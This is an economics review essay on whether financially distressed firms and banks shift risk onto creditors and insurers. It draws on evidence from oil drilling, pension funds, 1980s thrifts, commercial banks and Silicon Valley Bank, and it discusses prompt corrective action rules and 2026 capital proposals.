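Andrade and Kaplan (1998), in *How Costly is Financial (Not Economic) Distress?*, studied 31 companies with sound businesses that struggled with heavy debt from buyouts and similar deals. Distress cost these firms an estimated 10% to 20% of their value, but Andrade and Kaplan found no evidence that the firms made large or unusually risky investments or acquisitions. With only 31 firms, they could easily have missed a modest tendency to gamble.

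A larger study, *Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms* (Eisdorfer, 2008), points the other way. Firms normally invest less when the future is uncertain, because waiting lets them learn whether a project is likely to be profitable. Shareholders of a distressed firm have a reason to invest more, because uncertainty makes their option more valuable. Using 40 years of data, the study found that higher volatility raised investment by distressed firms, and that their investments created less value in uncertain times. The test is indirect, because it infers a taste for risk from the amount and timing of investment.

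*Risk-shifting, equity risk, and the distress puzzle* (Li, Lockwood and Miao) also reports that distressed firms tend to overinvest, destroy value and use up their cash. But bad management could produce the same pattern, since it leads to both poor investments and distress.

### Oil and gas drilling

A direct test of risk shifting requires a measure of how risky each firm's projects are and some firms that become distressed by accident. Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, found both in the American oil and gas industry. Firms there must report their spending on exploratory wells, drilled to find new fields or reservoirs, separately from their spending on development wells, drilled where they already know there is oil or gas. In his sample of 184 firms from 1997 to 2010, 26.4% of exploratory wells failed, compared with 4.3% of development wells.

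Exploration suits a firm close to bankruptcy. A well takes from one to a few months to drill, so a big discovery could come in time to save the firm. According to Gilje's 2015 draft, firms failed to recover their exploration spending in 27% of yearly observations, but in 13% they found reserves worth at least ten times what they had spent.

Firms did the opposite of what risk shifting predicts. Exploration averaged 32% of their investment, but the share was about a fifth lower, at roughly 25%, when a firm's debt relative to its value was in the top quarter of the sample. It was also about a quarter lower in the year before a bankruptcy, though the sample has only 16 bankruptcies.

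A firm might borrow more because it already plans safer investments, so Gilje also used two price collapses that the markets had not expected. In January 2008, the price of oil for that December in futures contracts (agreements to trade at a fixed price on a later date) was $94.05 a barrel, but the actual price was $41.12. The gap was much smaller for gas, which was $5.94 against a futures price of $9.00. Two firms with the same debt could therefore end the year in very different financial condition, depending on how much of each fuel they owned. The other collapse, in 1998, followed the Asian financial crisis and Russia's default.

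Gilje compared the firms that these collapses hit hardest with firms that had similar debts beforehand. He estimated each firm's chance of default with Robert Merton's 1974 model, which treats shares as an option on the firm's assets. The average chance rose from 3% to 44% for the hardest-hit firms and from 4% to 18% for the comparison firms. Relative to the comparison firms, the hardest-hit firms then cut exploration's share of total investment by about 24 percentage points, three quarters of its usual level. Total investment was similar in both groups afterwards. When Gilje repeated the comparison around 2001 and 2005, years without a collapse, he found no significant difference between the groups.

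This is the best evidence against risk shifting in ordinary firms, because the price collapses were outside the firms' control and the measure of risk is clear. A firm with a 44% chance of default is slightly more likely to survive than to fail, so extra variance would probably lower its chance of survival, but its shareholders would still gain from it. The cut in exploration suggests that someone other than the shareholders was guiding the decision, or that the shareholders had more to lose than in the simple model.

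Some firms may also have moved money into development wells to satisfy their lenders, which has little to do with attitudes to risk. *Drilling and Debt* (Gilje, Loutskina and Murphy, 2020) studied 69 oil and gas firms and found that those with heavy debts finished projects early, especially before renegotiating their loans, even though this lowered the projects' long-run returns. The paper links this to the need to create collateral, which is property that lenders can claim if a borrower doesn't pay. Development wells probably create collateral more reliably than exploration does.

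### After a hurricane

Hurricanes also push firms towards distress for reasons unrelated to their plans. *In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2019) found that moderately distressed industrial firms responded to a hurricane by moving into riskier and less valuable lines of business, closing low-risk divisions that were worth a lot relative to their assets. These firms later failed unusually often, though the storm damage itself may have caused some of the failures.

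Highly distressed firms did not raise their risk. Aretz and colleagues attribute this to creditors, who had gained control after the firms broke the terms of their loans. If so, the firms with the most reason to gamble were no longer free to do so. This may also explain Gilje's result, since the firms he studied were in serious trouble after the price collapses.

### Lenders' controls

Creditors know that shareholders may gamble, and they can charge for it in advance. Ignoring interest, a lender who expects a firm to choose the project that turns 100 into 160 or 20 would lend only 60 in return for a promise of 100. If the firm could guarantee to leave the assets alone, the lender would advance the full 100. The owners can therefore borrow less when lenders expect them to gamble, which gives them a reason to accept limits on risk-taking.

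Many of these limits are covenants, which are promises written into a loan. A financial covenant might require the firm to keep its debt below some multiple of its profits. If the firm breaks it, the lender can usually demand early repayment, and use that threat to make the firm change course. A covenant therefore works as a second threshold above bankruptcy. A firm that gambles in several steps may hit it after the first loss and no longer be free to take the remaining steps.

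None of the loans in Gilje's sample directly restricted exploration, but the firms that cut it most were those with more financial covenants and those closest to breaking one. These firms also tended to have more bank debt, and banks often watch borrowers more closely than scattered bondholders do.

Debt that falls due soon has a similar effect, because the firm must keep persuading lenders to renew it. Such debt also reduces what shareholders can gain from risk. For a firm with assets of 120 and debt of 100 due in a year, raising asset volatility from 30% to 40% adds about 3.75 to the value of the shares. If the debt is due in a month, the same increase adds about 0.25, because the assets are unlikely to fall below 100 in so short a time. In Gilje's sample, risk fell mainly at firms whose debt had a shorter-than-average maturity.

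But short-term debt doesn't discourage risk-taking by a firm that already owes more than it has. Its shareholders are like the investor near a deadline who needs an enormous bet, because they will soon get nothing unless something changes. Only the lender's power to refuse further credit restrains such a firm.

Creditors can also reduce the temptation by holding convertible debt, which they can exchange for shares to claim part of the gains. Suppose the creditors in the first example could swap their 100 for three quarters of the firm. If the project succeeded, they would convert and take 120 of the 160, leaving the original shareholders 40 instead of 60. The shareholders' average gain would fall from 30 to 20. They would still gamble, but they could now prefer a less wasteful alternative. Li, Lockwood and Miao found that the signs of risk shifting were concentrated in firms without convertible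 debt.

It isn't clear that firms choose their debt with this in mind. Gilje cites a 2001 survey by John Graham and Campbell Harvey, in which finance chiefs ranked risk shifting as the least important factor in deciding how long to borrow for and whether to issue convertible bonds.

### Reputation and careers

In Jensen and Meckling's basic model, the firm makes one decision and then ends. They recognized that the result changes if the firm will borrow again, because a reputation for gambling at creditors' expense would make later loans more expensive. This gives managers more reason to treat creditors well.

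Suppose a firm with assets of 100 and debts of 100 can repay its creditors and then raise money for future projects worth 70 to its shareholders. If it plays safe, the shareholders keep the 70. If it takes a gamble that is equally likely to leave it with assets of 160 or 20, they get either 130 (the 60 left after repaying debts, plus the 70) or nothing. That averages 65, so they prefer to play safe. If the future projects were worth less than 60, they would prefer to gamble.

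Future profits deter gambling only while the firm can still reach them safely. If its assets had already fallen to 90, it would go bankrupt and lose the future projects unless it gambled and won, so the prospect of those profits would make gambling more attractive.

Managers also have their own reasons for caution. A manager who expects to lose the job in a bankruptcy but gain little if the firm does very well has something close to a threshold payoff. As long as the firm is more likely to survive than to fail, that manager should cut risk even if the shareholders would like more. This fits Gilje's results and a study he cites by Todd Gormley and David Matsa, in which firms facing new legal liabilities bought other businesses to diversify.

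Career worries alone probably can't explain the drilling results, though. Managers of firms with long-term bonds fear unemployment as much as managers of firms with bank loans, but the cuts in exploration were concentrated at firms with bank loans, short maturities and tight covenants, which suggests that pressure from lenders played a part. The evidence isn't conclusive, because firms choose their own kind of debt, and cautious managers may choose to borrow from banks.

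### Pension funds

Company pension funds are a useful comparison because loan agreements rarely limit how they invest. In a defined-benefit plan, the firm promises its workers a set pension and must make up any shortfall in the fund. If the firm goes bankrupt, a US government agency, the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), takes over the plan and covers most of the shortfall. A risky investment that succeeds reduces what the firm must pay into the fund, but if it fails and the firm goes bankrupt, the PBGC bears much of the loss.

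Rauh (2009), in *Risk Shifting versus Risk Management*, found that weak firms with poorly funded pension plans put more of their pension money into safe assets such as government debt and cash, while strong firms with well-funded plans held more shares. He found the same pattern when he followed individual firms over time. The weak firms seem to have the most to gain from risky investments, but a weak firm that can still avoid bankruptcy has good reason to be careful, because a loss in the fund would force it to find extra cash when it has little to spare.

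Li, Yao and Ying (2024) point to two other studies that found less investment risk at firms with a higher risk of bankruptcy. They also note that company pension funds were already investing aggressively in the 1950s and 1960s, before the PBGC existed, so its insurance can't be the only reason for risky portfolios.

Some researchers think that these tests include too many firms that have no reason to gamble. *Risk shifting in pension investment* argues that a firm has a reason to gamble with its pension plan only when the firm is distressed and the plan is severely underfunded, since otherwise the firm will probably have to cover any losses. Using changes in pension portfolios and records of terminated plans, it finds evidence consistent with risk shifting when both conditions hold. The effect is weaker in the United Kingdom, where riskier plans pay higher insurance premiums.

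*In Good Times and in Bad* finds no general tendency for American firms with high business or financial risk to take more risk with their pension funds, but it finds some evidence that they do so in severe downturns such as the global financial crisis. It also finds that firms short of cash or profits make more aggressive assumptions about their pension plans. For example, a firm that assumes a higher return on its investments can report a smaller shortfall without buying any risky assets.

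## Banks close to failure

Banks run on far more debt than the oil and gas firms that Gilje studied. *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2020) reports that those firms' debts averaged 52% of their assets, against more than 90% for American banks. A fairly small fall in the value of its loans can therefore leave a bank owing more than it owns. Its shareholders then have the same reason to take risks as those of any firm close to bankruptcy. When an insolvent or nearly insolvent institution takes risks in the hope of becoming solvent again, economists call it gambling for resurrection.

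A bank's main creditors, its depositors, also have little reason to object, because most of them know that a government insurer will repay them if the bank fails. Suppose a bank owes insured depositors 100 and has assets worth 95. It can keep its assets, or move the money into property loans that are equally likely to leave it with 120 or 60.

| | Assets | Depositors get | Shareholders get | Insurer pays |
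|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold on | 95 | 100 | 0 | 5 |
| Gamble succeeds | 120 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Gamble fails | 60 | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| Average with the gamble | 90 | 100 | 10 | 20 |

On average, the gamble loses 5, with the shareholders gaining 10 and the insurer losing 15. An ordinary lender would charge for that risk or refuse to renew the loan. But the depositors get 100 either way, so the bank can attract more of them with a slightly higher interest rate and gamble with their money too.

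Robert Merton showed in 1977 that deposit insurance amounts to a put option, which is the right to sell something at a fixed price. When a bank fails, the insurer in effect buys its assets for the full amount of the deposits, whatever the assets are worth. Like any option, this one gains value as risk rises. For a bank with assets of 100 and deposits of 95, by the standard formula, one year of insurance is worth 0.39 if the volatility of the assets is 5%, and 1.89 if it is 10%. If the insurer charges the same premium in both cases, the shareholders of the riskier bank keep the extra 1.50.

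As in other firms, managers who mainly fear losing their jobs may prefer a gamble that usually keeps the bank open, even if it leaves little for the shareholders.

### Charter value

A bank also has charter value, which is the future profit it would lose if regulators closed it. Charter value discourages the bank from gambling, just as an indebted firm will turn down a gamble if it could lose valuable future projects.

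Ben-David and colleagues cite Michael Keeley (1990), among others, for the finding that banks with low charter value take more risk. In a 1994 model by Javier Suarez, a bank with more market power expects higher profits and therefore takes less risk.

As with those projects, a bank loses this restraint once it can keep its charter only by gambling. An insolvent bank that regulators are about to close is in that position. If they let it stay open, it may be able to slowly earn its way back to solvency, which gives it a reason to be careful.

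### American thrifts in the 1980s

Thrifts, which include savings and loan associations, funded long fixed-rate mortgages with short-term deposits. When interest rates rose sharply in the late 1970s, they had to pay depositors more while their old mortgages kept earning the same, and many became insolvent. Counting on rates to fall again, regulators lowered the required capital from about 5% of assets to almost nothing between 1980 and 1986, and they let many insolvent thrifts stay open. Thrifts also gained new powers to make riskier kinds of loans, while the insurer still charged premiums that ignored risk and the regulator had fewer examiners, so conditions strongly favored gambling.

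DeGennaro, Lang and Thomson (1991), in *Troubled Savings and Loan Institutions*, followed the 300 largest of the 998 thrifts that failed to meet their capital requirements at the end of 1979. Ten years later, 13% had recovered and 55% had failed or merged. The rest were still open, with less capital than the 1979 rules required. In the early 1980s, the thrifts that later recovered ran their businesses much like those that later failed. By the middle of the decade, the thrifts that later recovered were keeping risk low, while those that never recovered grew fast, bought riskier assets and relied on riskier deposits.

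DeGennaro and colleagues considered whether all the thrifts took the same gamble and some were luckier. If so, the recovered thrifts should have taken as much risk as the others, but they took less. The comparison still doesn't show that gambling caused the failures. A thrift whose finances were already improving had more to protect, so recovery may have led to caution as well as caution to recovery.

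The motive is also uncertain. DeGennaro and colleagues found no sign that managers of the unsuccessful thrifts spent more on perks, and suggest that these managers may simply have been less lucky or less able. Fraud explains some of the worst cases. When regulators closed Vernon Savings and Loan in Texas in 1987, 96% of its loans were in default. A former official at the insurer blamed failures like this one on fraud, incompetence and criminality rather than on the thrifts' new powers.

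Share prices provide some evidence of the incentive itself. Elijah Brewer found in 1990 that when thrifts adopted riskier strategies, shares of the already risky thrifts earned higher returns than shares of the safer ones. Deposit insurance would produce this result, because the insurer bears more of the loss when a thrift has little capital of its own.

### What distressed commercial banks do

Ben-David and colleagues tested whether distressed banks in general behave this way. They used quarterly reports from nearly all American commercial banks for 1985–1994 and 2005–2014, about 740,000 observations. Each period includes a banking crisis.

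In the study, a bank counts as distressed if both its equity ratio and its Z-score are in the bottom tenth for its period. The equity ratio is shareholders' equity divided by assets. The Z-score is the sum of the equity ratio and the bank's average return on assets, divided by the standard deviation of that return. It measures how many standard deviations the return would have to fall below its average to wipe out the bank's equity. For example, a bank with an equity ratio of 6%, an average quarterly return of 0.2% and a standard deviation of 0.2% has a Z-score of 31, which was about the cut-off for the bottom tenth in the later period.

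About 4% of observations in the first period and 3% in the second met both tests. These banks were roughly 20 percentage points more likely than others to fail within three years, compared with an average failure rate of about 2%. The measure therefore identifies banks in real trouble, but most of them survived.

Distressed banks became smaller. The table gives the change over the following year, relative to other banks in the same quarter.

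| | 1985–1994 | 2009–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | −8.3% | −10.2% |
| Loans | −8.9% | −9.5% |
| Branches | −3.4% | −5.9% |
| Employees | −7.1% | −7.4% |

The banks also cut dividends by 25% to 30% and raised new equity, mostly from their parent companies. They paid slightly lower deposit rates than other banks, and their deposits shrank by about 9%, whereas a bank that wanted to gamble would have paid more to attract deposits.

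Outside the crises, the equity ratio of distressed banks rose by about 0.8 percentage points more than that of other banks over the next year. This took deliberate action, because distressed banks were losing about 7% of their equity every quarter. The average distressed bank in the first period had an equity ratio of 4.3%, which would have fallen to about 3.2% within a year if the bank had done nothing to offset its losses.

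The rise was about the same in the crisis of 1988–1990. In 2009–2011 it was only about 0.3 points, except at banks that received government capital, where it was again about 0.8. Ben-David and colleagues suggest that investors were unwilling to put money into banks that the government had not chosen to support.

The evidence on the riskiness of the banks' assets is less convincing. Z-scores more than doubled within a year, and earnings became steadier. But a bank that enters the sample because its earnings have just swung sharply will usually have steadier earnings a year later even if it changes nothing. Schwarz found a similar effect in mutual funds. Ben-David and colleagues guard against this in their balance-sheet results by controlling for earlier changes and, in the second period, by comparing banks with their own five-year average. Cutting dividends and branches is also a decision,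 so chance doesn't explain it. Loans to the banks' own executives, a possible way of hiding extra risk, also fell.

### Banks that failed, and risks nobody saw

A bank drops out of the data when it fails, so if the banks that gambled failed within the year, the data would cover only the careful ones. To check this, Ben-David and colleagues measured changes over one quarter instead of four, which leaves less time for banks to disappear. The rise in equity ratios was noisier but about as fast. They also looked at banks in the quarters before failure. These banks mostly cut assets, deposits and staff even more than the distressed banks that survived, but their equity ratios still fell sharply because they made large losses and most of them raised no new equity.

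In the first period, distressed banks that later failed paid higher deposit rates than those that survived. This looks more like gambling, since they may have been raising money for a last bet, but they may instead have had to pay more to stop worried customers from leaving.

An earlier version of the study, *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (2019), stated that none of its results fitted gambling for resurrection. The more careful 2020 version says that some distressed banks probably do take more risk, and that the others might have cut risk even further without deposit insurance. It also says that banks could raise risks that don't appear in their reports, but that this is unlikely on average because those risks would have to be invisible to the banks' trading partners too.

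Two other limits seem more important. The theory's strongest prediction is about banks with nothing left to lose. Most banks in the sample were distressed but solvent on paper, with equity worth 4% to 6% of assets and a good chance of survival, so many still had a charter to protect. The sample also leaves out thrifts, which were at the centre of the 1980s crisis and which regulators let stay open while insolvent. The results show that commercial banks didn't copy the thrifts, but the thrifts may still have gambled.

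Book equity can also be misleading. When Ben-David and colleagues used the market value of equity to identify distressed banks among those with traded shares, equity ratios still rose afterwards, but the increase was no longer statistically significant.

### The rate rises of 2022

When the Federal Reserve raised interest rates quickly in 2022, the bonds and fixed-rate loans that banks already held lost about $2 trillion in value, or roughly a tenth of the banks' assets. A bank can protect itself with an interest rate swap, in which it pays a fixed rate and receives one that rises with the market. But Granja, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found in *Book Value Risk Management of Banks* that swaps covered only about 6% of American bank assets.

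This paper replaced a 2023 paper in which Jiang and three colleagues reported that the banks with the most fragile funding cut their hedges as rates rose, and asked in the title whether those banks were gambling for resurrection. In their June 2025 revision, Granja and colleagues keep the finding but put much less weight on it. They leave both the cuts and the gambling out of the abstract, and in the text they only speculate that the banks were gambling.

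The clearest case is Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. It had hedged about 12% of its securities at the end of 2021 and 0.4% a year later. The duration of its assets, which is roughly the percentage of their value they lose when interest rates rise by one point, rose from 3.7 to 5.6. Selling hedges that had become profitable gave the bank an immediate gain and left it betting that rates would fall. If they didn't, its creditors and the deposit insurer would bear much of the loss.

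Granja and colleagues argue that other banks also cut their hedging. They sorted the listed banks that reported hedges into four groups by how much their hedging had changed, and in the bottom group it fell by about 3% of assets. That is weak evidence by itself, because the bottom group would contain the largest falls whatever the typical bank did. Their better evidence is that banks with less capital and more uninsured deposits cut their swaps by more than others did, when a bank that feared a run should have done the opposite.

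*Underwater* (Fuster, Paligorova and Vickery, 2025, revised 2026) examines individual bonds held by the 30 to 35 largest banks, those with at least $100 billion in assets. These banks changed their hedging little, and hedges removed about 10% to 15% of the interest rate risk in their bond portfolios throughout 2020–2023. But the banks cut their purchases of new bonds from about 20% of the portfolio per quarter in 2021 to 3% or 4%, and the new bonds had a duration about one year shorter. Fuster and colleagues conclude that this behavior is hard to reconcile with banks wanting more risk.

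They attribute the rising risk mostly to a mechanical effect. More than half of these banks' bonds were backed by mortgages. When rates rise, fewer homeowners refinance, so the bonds take longer to pay out and become more sensitive to further rises. Risk grew most at banks that had held many such bonds in 2019, before rates rose, and these holdings were unrelated to the usual measures of an incentive to shift risk. The same effect probably accounts for some of the increase at Silicon Valley Bank, whose bonds were mostly mortgage-backed.

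### Refusing to take a loss

The large banks could have reduced their risk by selling bonds, but they sold unusually few. In a typical quarter of 2022–2023, they sold about 9% of the bonds that were worth at least their recorded value, and about 1% of those worth less. Selling a bond at a loss would have forced them to record the loss. Fuster and colleagues found that the reluctance to sell at a loss was more than twice as strong at banks whose regulatory capital did not reflect losses on unsold bonds. At those banks, a loss reduced regulatory capital only when the bond was sold.

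Capital requirements therefore acted as a threshold, but one based on recorded capital. An article by Robert Litan, Martin Lowy and Lawrence White, which Fuster and colleagues quote, describes the choice that Silicon Valley Bank faced in March 2022. Its bonds had lost about $7 billion in value, and its equity was $16 billion. Selling the bonds would have reduced its risk but wiped out almost half of its recorded equity. The bank kept them, and when it announced a sale a year later, depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

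Many banks also relabelled bonds as ones they intended to hold to maturity, which let them record the bonds at cost. Granja and colleagues estimate that banks moved nearly $1 trillion of bonds this way in 2021 and 2022 and avoided recording about $175 billion of losses. Weaker banks were more likely to do it. Relabelling can help a weak bank avoid pressure to raise capital or cut risk, though it doesn't make the bank riskier.

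Leaving an existing risk in place can also be a gamble. Granja and colleagues model a bank that would survive higher rates unless its depositors ran. Suppose the bank would need a payment of 5 from an insurance contract to protect it against a run, the contract costs 10% more than its fair price, and a run has a 5% chance of happening if rates rise. The extra cost is 0.5. If the bank's equity would be worth 8 without a run, avoiding the run saves the shareholders only 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, so they leave the bank exposed. They would buy the contract if the equity were worth more than 10, or if a run were more likely. Such a bank has added no risk, so a study that looks for banks raising their risk would miss it.

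### How common gambling is

Other studies also give mixed results. Koudstaal and van Wijnbergen (2012), as cited by Ben-David and colleagues, found that American banks whose share price had slumped tended to move into riskier assets. Baldursson and Portes (2013) found that Icelandic banks refinanced loans to their own shareholders and other big borrowers after the financial turmoil of August 2007. But American banks that lost heavily when oil prices fell in 2014 reduced their debts, and about a third of Italian banks that suffered large drops in profit recovered, typically by cutting credit to their riskiest borrowers.

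In *Failing Banks* (2024), Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner study American bank failures since the 1860s. Failing banks typically suffered mounting losses and relied increasingly on expensive funding for years before they closed. In recent decades, rapid lending growth often came before the losses. This suggests that many banks took their fatal risks while they still looked healthy, which is a different problem from gambling after a loss. The growing use of expensive funding could be a sign of gambling, but a bank that is losing ordinary depositors would also need it.

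The evidence suggests that only a few commercial banks gamble when close to failure. Averages can easily hide them. Ben-David and colleagues measured an average fall in assets of about 8.3% in their first period. That average would result if nine in ten distressed banks cut their assets by 11.5% and the tenth grew by 20%. The few that gamble could still cost the insurer a great deal, because the banks that grow have the most money at stake when they fail.

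Thrifts in the mid-1980s are the best evidence of more widespread gambling, because risky growth was typical of the large group that never recovered. They were also free to gamble for years, as few commercial banks have been.

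## Rules that make regulators act before a bank fails

Economists use the term "forbearance" for the leniency that let insolvent thrifts stay open. The usual remedy is for regulators to step in while a bank's owners still have their own money to lose, as American law has required since the early 1990s.

### The cost of waiting

At the end of 1982, 415 thrifts owed more than the recorded value of their tangible assets. Closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, according to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits. The crisis eventually cost about $160 billion.

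The gap between those figures probably overstates the cost of waiting. The $25 billion is based on assuming that the insolvent thrifts' debts exceeded their tangible assets by 10%. *The Cost of Buying Time* (Thomson, 1993) reports that the economist Edward Kane put the shortfall at $100 billion as early as 1982. The $160 billion also covers thrifts that got into trouble later, probably including some of the more than 200 that opened in 1984 and 1985.

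Philip Bartholomew made a more careful estimate in 1991, using 1,130 thrifts that regulators had closed since 1980 or were about to close. He found that delay had added $66 billion in 1990 dollars, about half the total cost. Thrifts closed in 1981 had been insolvent for about five months on average and cost the insurer 5.5 cents per dollar of assets. For thrifts closed in 1988, those averages were 42 months and 31 cents.

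Kane and Yu (1994) point out in *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab* that Bartholomew's sample leaves out thrifts that recovered because they had more time. Ramon DeGennaro and James Thomson avoided this problem by following 952 thrifts that fell short of their capital requirements at the end of 1979. Delayed closures still cost more than twice as much as closing all 952 in 1980 would have.

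George Benston and Mike Carhill used data from 1985 to 1989 to argue that many troubled thrifts avoided excessive risks and that forbearance, or letting insolvent thrifts stay open, saved taxpayers money. Kane and Yu used the same data but estimated the market value of each thrift's assets and debts. In 1987, 367 of 1,194 insolvent thrifts became solvent again, so waiting sometimes worked. But on average the cost of closing the remaining thrifts rose, and the gains from recoveries went mostly to private owners.

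### Regulators who gambled

Kane argued that the regulators were gambling too, betting that interest rates would fall and make the thrifts solvent again. In the earlier example of an insolvent bank, closing it at once costs the insurer 5, while letting it gamble costs 20 on average. But half the time the gamble succeeds, and the regulators never have to report a loss. Officials who mainly want to avoid a failure during their own term therefore have something close to a threshold payoff.

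In their bet on interest rates, thrifts also stood to gain less from a fall than they would lose from a rise, because homeowners refinance their old mortgages when rates fall.

Regulators made the thrifts look healthier by changing the accounting rules. Suppose a thrift had deposits of $100,000 and a mortgage whose market value had dropped to $80,000. A healthy thrift that acquired this thrift could record the $20,000 difference as an asset called goodwill and count it as capital. By the end of 1983, goodwill made up about two thirds of the industry's regulatory capital. Because regulators could base enforcement action only on regulatory capital, the change also made it harder for them to act against insolvent thrifts.

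Regulators had few alternatives. The thrifts' insurer held only $6.3 billion in reserves, and the Reagan administration opposed spending government money to close thrifts. Thomson accepts that regulators could not have closed many thrifts without that money, even if they had wanted to.

### Why early closure discourages gambling

Suppose a bank has assets of 104 and owes depositors 100, so the owners' stake is 4. The bank can make a series of bets, each equally likely to win or lose 4. If the regulator closes the bank after a loss, the first bet leaves the owners with either 8 or nothing. That averages 4, so they gain nothing by betting.

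If the regulator lets the bank bet again after a loss, the owners have an even chance of getting their 4 back, which raises their average outcome from 4 to 5. The extra 1 comes from the insurer, which pays 4 in the one case in four where both bets lose.

Early closure works only if losses build up gradually and regulators can see them. If the bank made a single bet of 8, it would end up with 112 or 96, and the owners would get 6 on average, because nobody could step in between the bet and the loss.

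### Prompt corrective action

In 1991 Congress limited regulators' discretion by passing the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act. The act created a system called prompt corrective action, which sorts banks into five categories by their capital, roughly the part of a bank's funding that it doesn't have to repay. The table shows the minimum ratios in use since 2015.

| Category | Common equity | Tier 1 capital | Total capital | Leverage ratio |
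|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 6.5% | 8% | 10% | 5% |
| Adequately capitalized | 4.5% | 6% | 8% | 4% |
| Undercapitalized | below 4.5% | below 6% | below 8% | below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | below 3% | below 4% | below 6% | below 3% |

Common equity is the shareholders' own money, and the next two columns add other funding that can absorb losses. The ratios in all three columns divide capital by risk-weighted assets, which count safe assets at less than their full value. The leverage ratio divides Tier 1 capital by total assets. A bank that misses even one minimum drops to a lower category. It is critically undercapitalized if its tangible equity is 2% of total assets or less. Small banks can choose a simpler test with one leverage ratio.

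The restrictions tighten as capital falls:

- No bank may pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalized.
- An adequately capitalized bank needs the FDIC's permission to take deposits through brokers, which many thrifts had used to grow quickly.
- An undercapitalized bank must submit a plan to restore its capital and limit its growth. It also needs approval for acquisitions, new branches and new lines of business.
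- For a significantly undercapitalized bank, the regulator must go further, for example by making it sell shares or merge, capping the interest it pays on deposits, or replacing its managers.
- The regulator must generally close a critically undercapitalized bank within 90 days. It can choose another course only if the FDIC agrees and the two document why that would better limit the insurance fund's long-term losses.

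The 2% line is meant to leave enough to pay depositors in full, but it probably isn't high enough to cover the cost of closing a bank. Kane and Yu cite an estimate that legal and administrative costs at banks closed between 1985 and 1988 averaged 10% of assets. Thomson thought that far too high, but his own figure of 3.5% is still above the 2% line.

### Capital falls late

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the system in its *Assessment of Regulators' Use of Prompt Corrective Action Provisions* (2007) and found that regulators had generally followed the rules. The number of banks and thrifts in the three lowest categories had fallen from 1,235 in 1992 to 14 in 2005, partly because the economy was strong. But GAO warned that capital is a lagging indicator, because a bank's problems usually show up elsewhere first. In most of the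 cases it reviewed, regulators had acted before capital fell.

*Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (GAO, 2011) examined how the rules worked in a harder test, the financial crisis. From 2006 to September 2010, 569 banks fell into the three lowest capital categories. Of these, 270 failed, each at a loss to the insurance fund. Only 30 were both adequately capitalized and off the FDIC's list of problem banks by the end of the period.

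The median loss on the 270 failed banks was 27.7% of assets. It was 29.1% for another 25 banks that failed without first entering the three lowest categories. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO found that prompt corrective action was associated with losses 1 to 3 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The large median losses suggest that many banks' assets were worth far less than their accounts showed by the time the rules applied.

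We can't tell from the comparison how many banks avoided trouble because of the rules. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds that trigger regulatory action. But Ben-David and colleagues found that distressed banks were already shrinking in 1985–1994, a period mostly before the rules took effect, so the rules are unlikely to be the only restraint.

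GAO also tested other warning signs. An increase of one standard deviation in bad loans raised a bank's chance of failing within a year from about 2.8% to 7.8%. Heavy concentration in one kind of lending and a shortage of assets that could be sold quickly also predicted failure. A model combining such measures gave the 25 banks that bypassed the system an average failure risk of about 20%, compared with 3% for healthy banks.

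GAO recommended that regulators consider extra triggers based on such measures. These could prompt action sooner, but they would also apply to some banks that would have recovered without help. Regulators often already knew about the problems, since more than 80% of failed banks had been on a watch list, for more than a year on average. Even so, they often took no enforcement action until the last days before failure.

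### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank was well capitalized on paper when it failed in March 2023. At the time, all but the largest banks could make a one-time choice to leave most unrealized gains and losses out of their regulatory capital, and Silicon Valley Bank had done so.

Silicon Valley Bank's parent company reported in its 2022 accounts that the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their recorded value, a loss almost as large as its equity. Bonds it might sell earlier, called available for sale, had lost another $2.5 billion. In the run that followed its bond sale, depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day. Regulators closed the bank the next day, before it had fallen into any of the lower capital categories.

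GAO's 2011 report had described the same weakness. Regulators told GAO that banks with sudden shortages of cash often failed before prompt corrective action began.

### Counting unrealized losses

In March 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC proposed closing part of this gap. Their proposal, *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2026), would require banks with at least $100 billion in assets to count unrealized gains and losses on available-for-sale bonds in their regulatory capital, as the largest banks already do. The change would phase in over five years. The public comment period closed on June 18.

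The proposal would have done little about Silicon Valley Bank, because most of its losses were on bonds it planned to hold to maturity. Counting only the $2.5 billion in losses on its other bonds would have left it well capitalized.

Counting unrealized losses could still noticeably affect today's banks. Walker (2026), in *US regionals take $18bn AOCI hit in Q3*, reports that these losses reached 15% of common equity at American regional banks in the third quarter of 2026. For a bank with a common equity ratio of 10%, counting losses of that size would lower the ratio to 8.5%, still above the 6.5% line.

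Other parts of the same proposal lower capital requirements. The agencies estimate that counting unrealized losses would raise requirements for the affected holding companies by 3.1% on average over the long run, while new risk weights would cut them by 6.1%. Requirements for smaller holding companies would fall by 7.8%. Capital would therefore reflect falling bond prices sooner, but the rules would require less of it.

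### Staying above the line on paper

A threshold based on recorded capital gives banks a reason to manage how much capital they record as well as how much risk they take, as the large banks' reluctance to sell bonds at a loss showed. The agencies point out that a bank may need the cash from such a sale.

Counting the losses would remove that reason to hold on to available-for-sale bonds, but it would also give banks a new reason to label bonds as held to maturity, as many did in 2021 and 2022. Under the proposal, losses from before the relabelling could still count, but later ones would not.

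Risk weights mainly reflect the chance that a borrower won't repay, so a bank can also take on a lot of interest rate risk by buying long-term government bonds, with little effect on its risk-weighted ratios. A bank close to a line could gamble this way without appearing to take more risk.

### Warnings before capital falls

Because a bank's capital falls late in its decline, early action depends on bank examiners. On August 27, 2026, the OCC and FDIC finalized a rule that directs examiners to focus on material financial risks and limits supervisory lookbacks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*).

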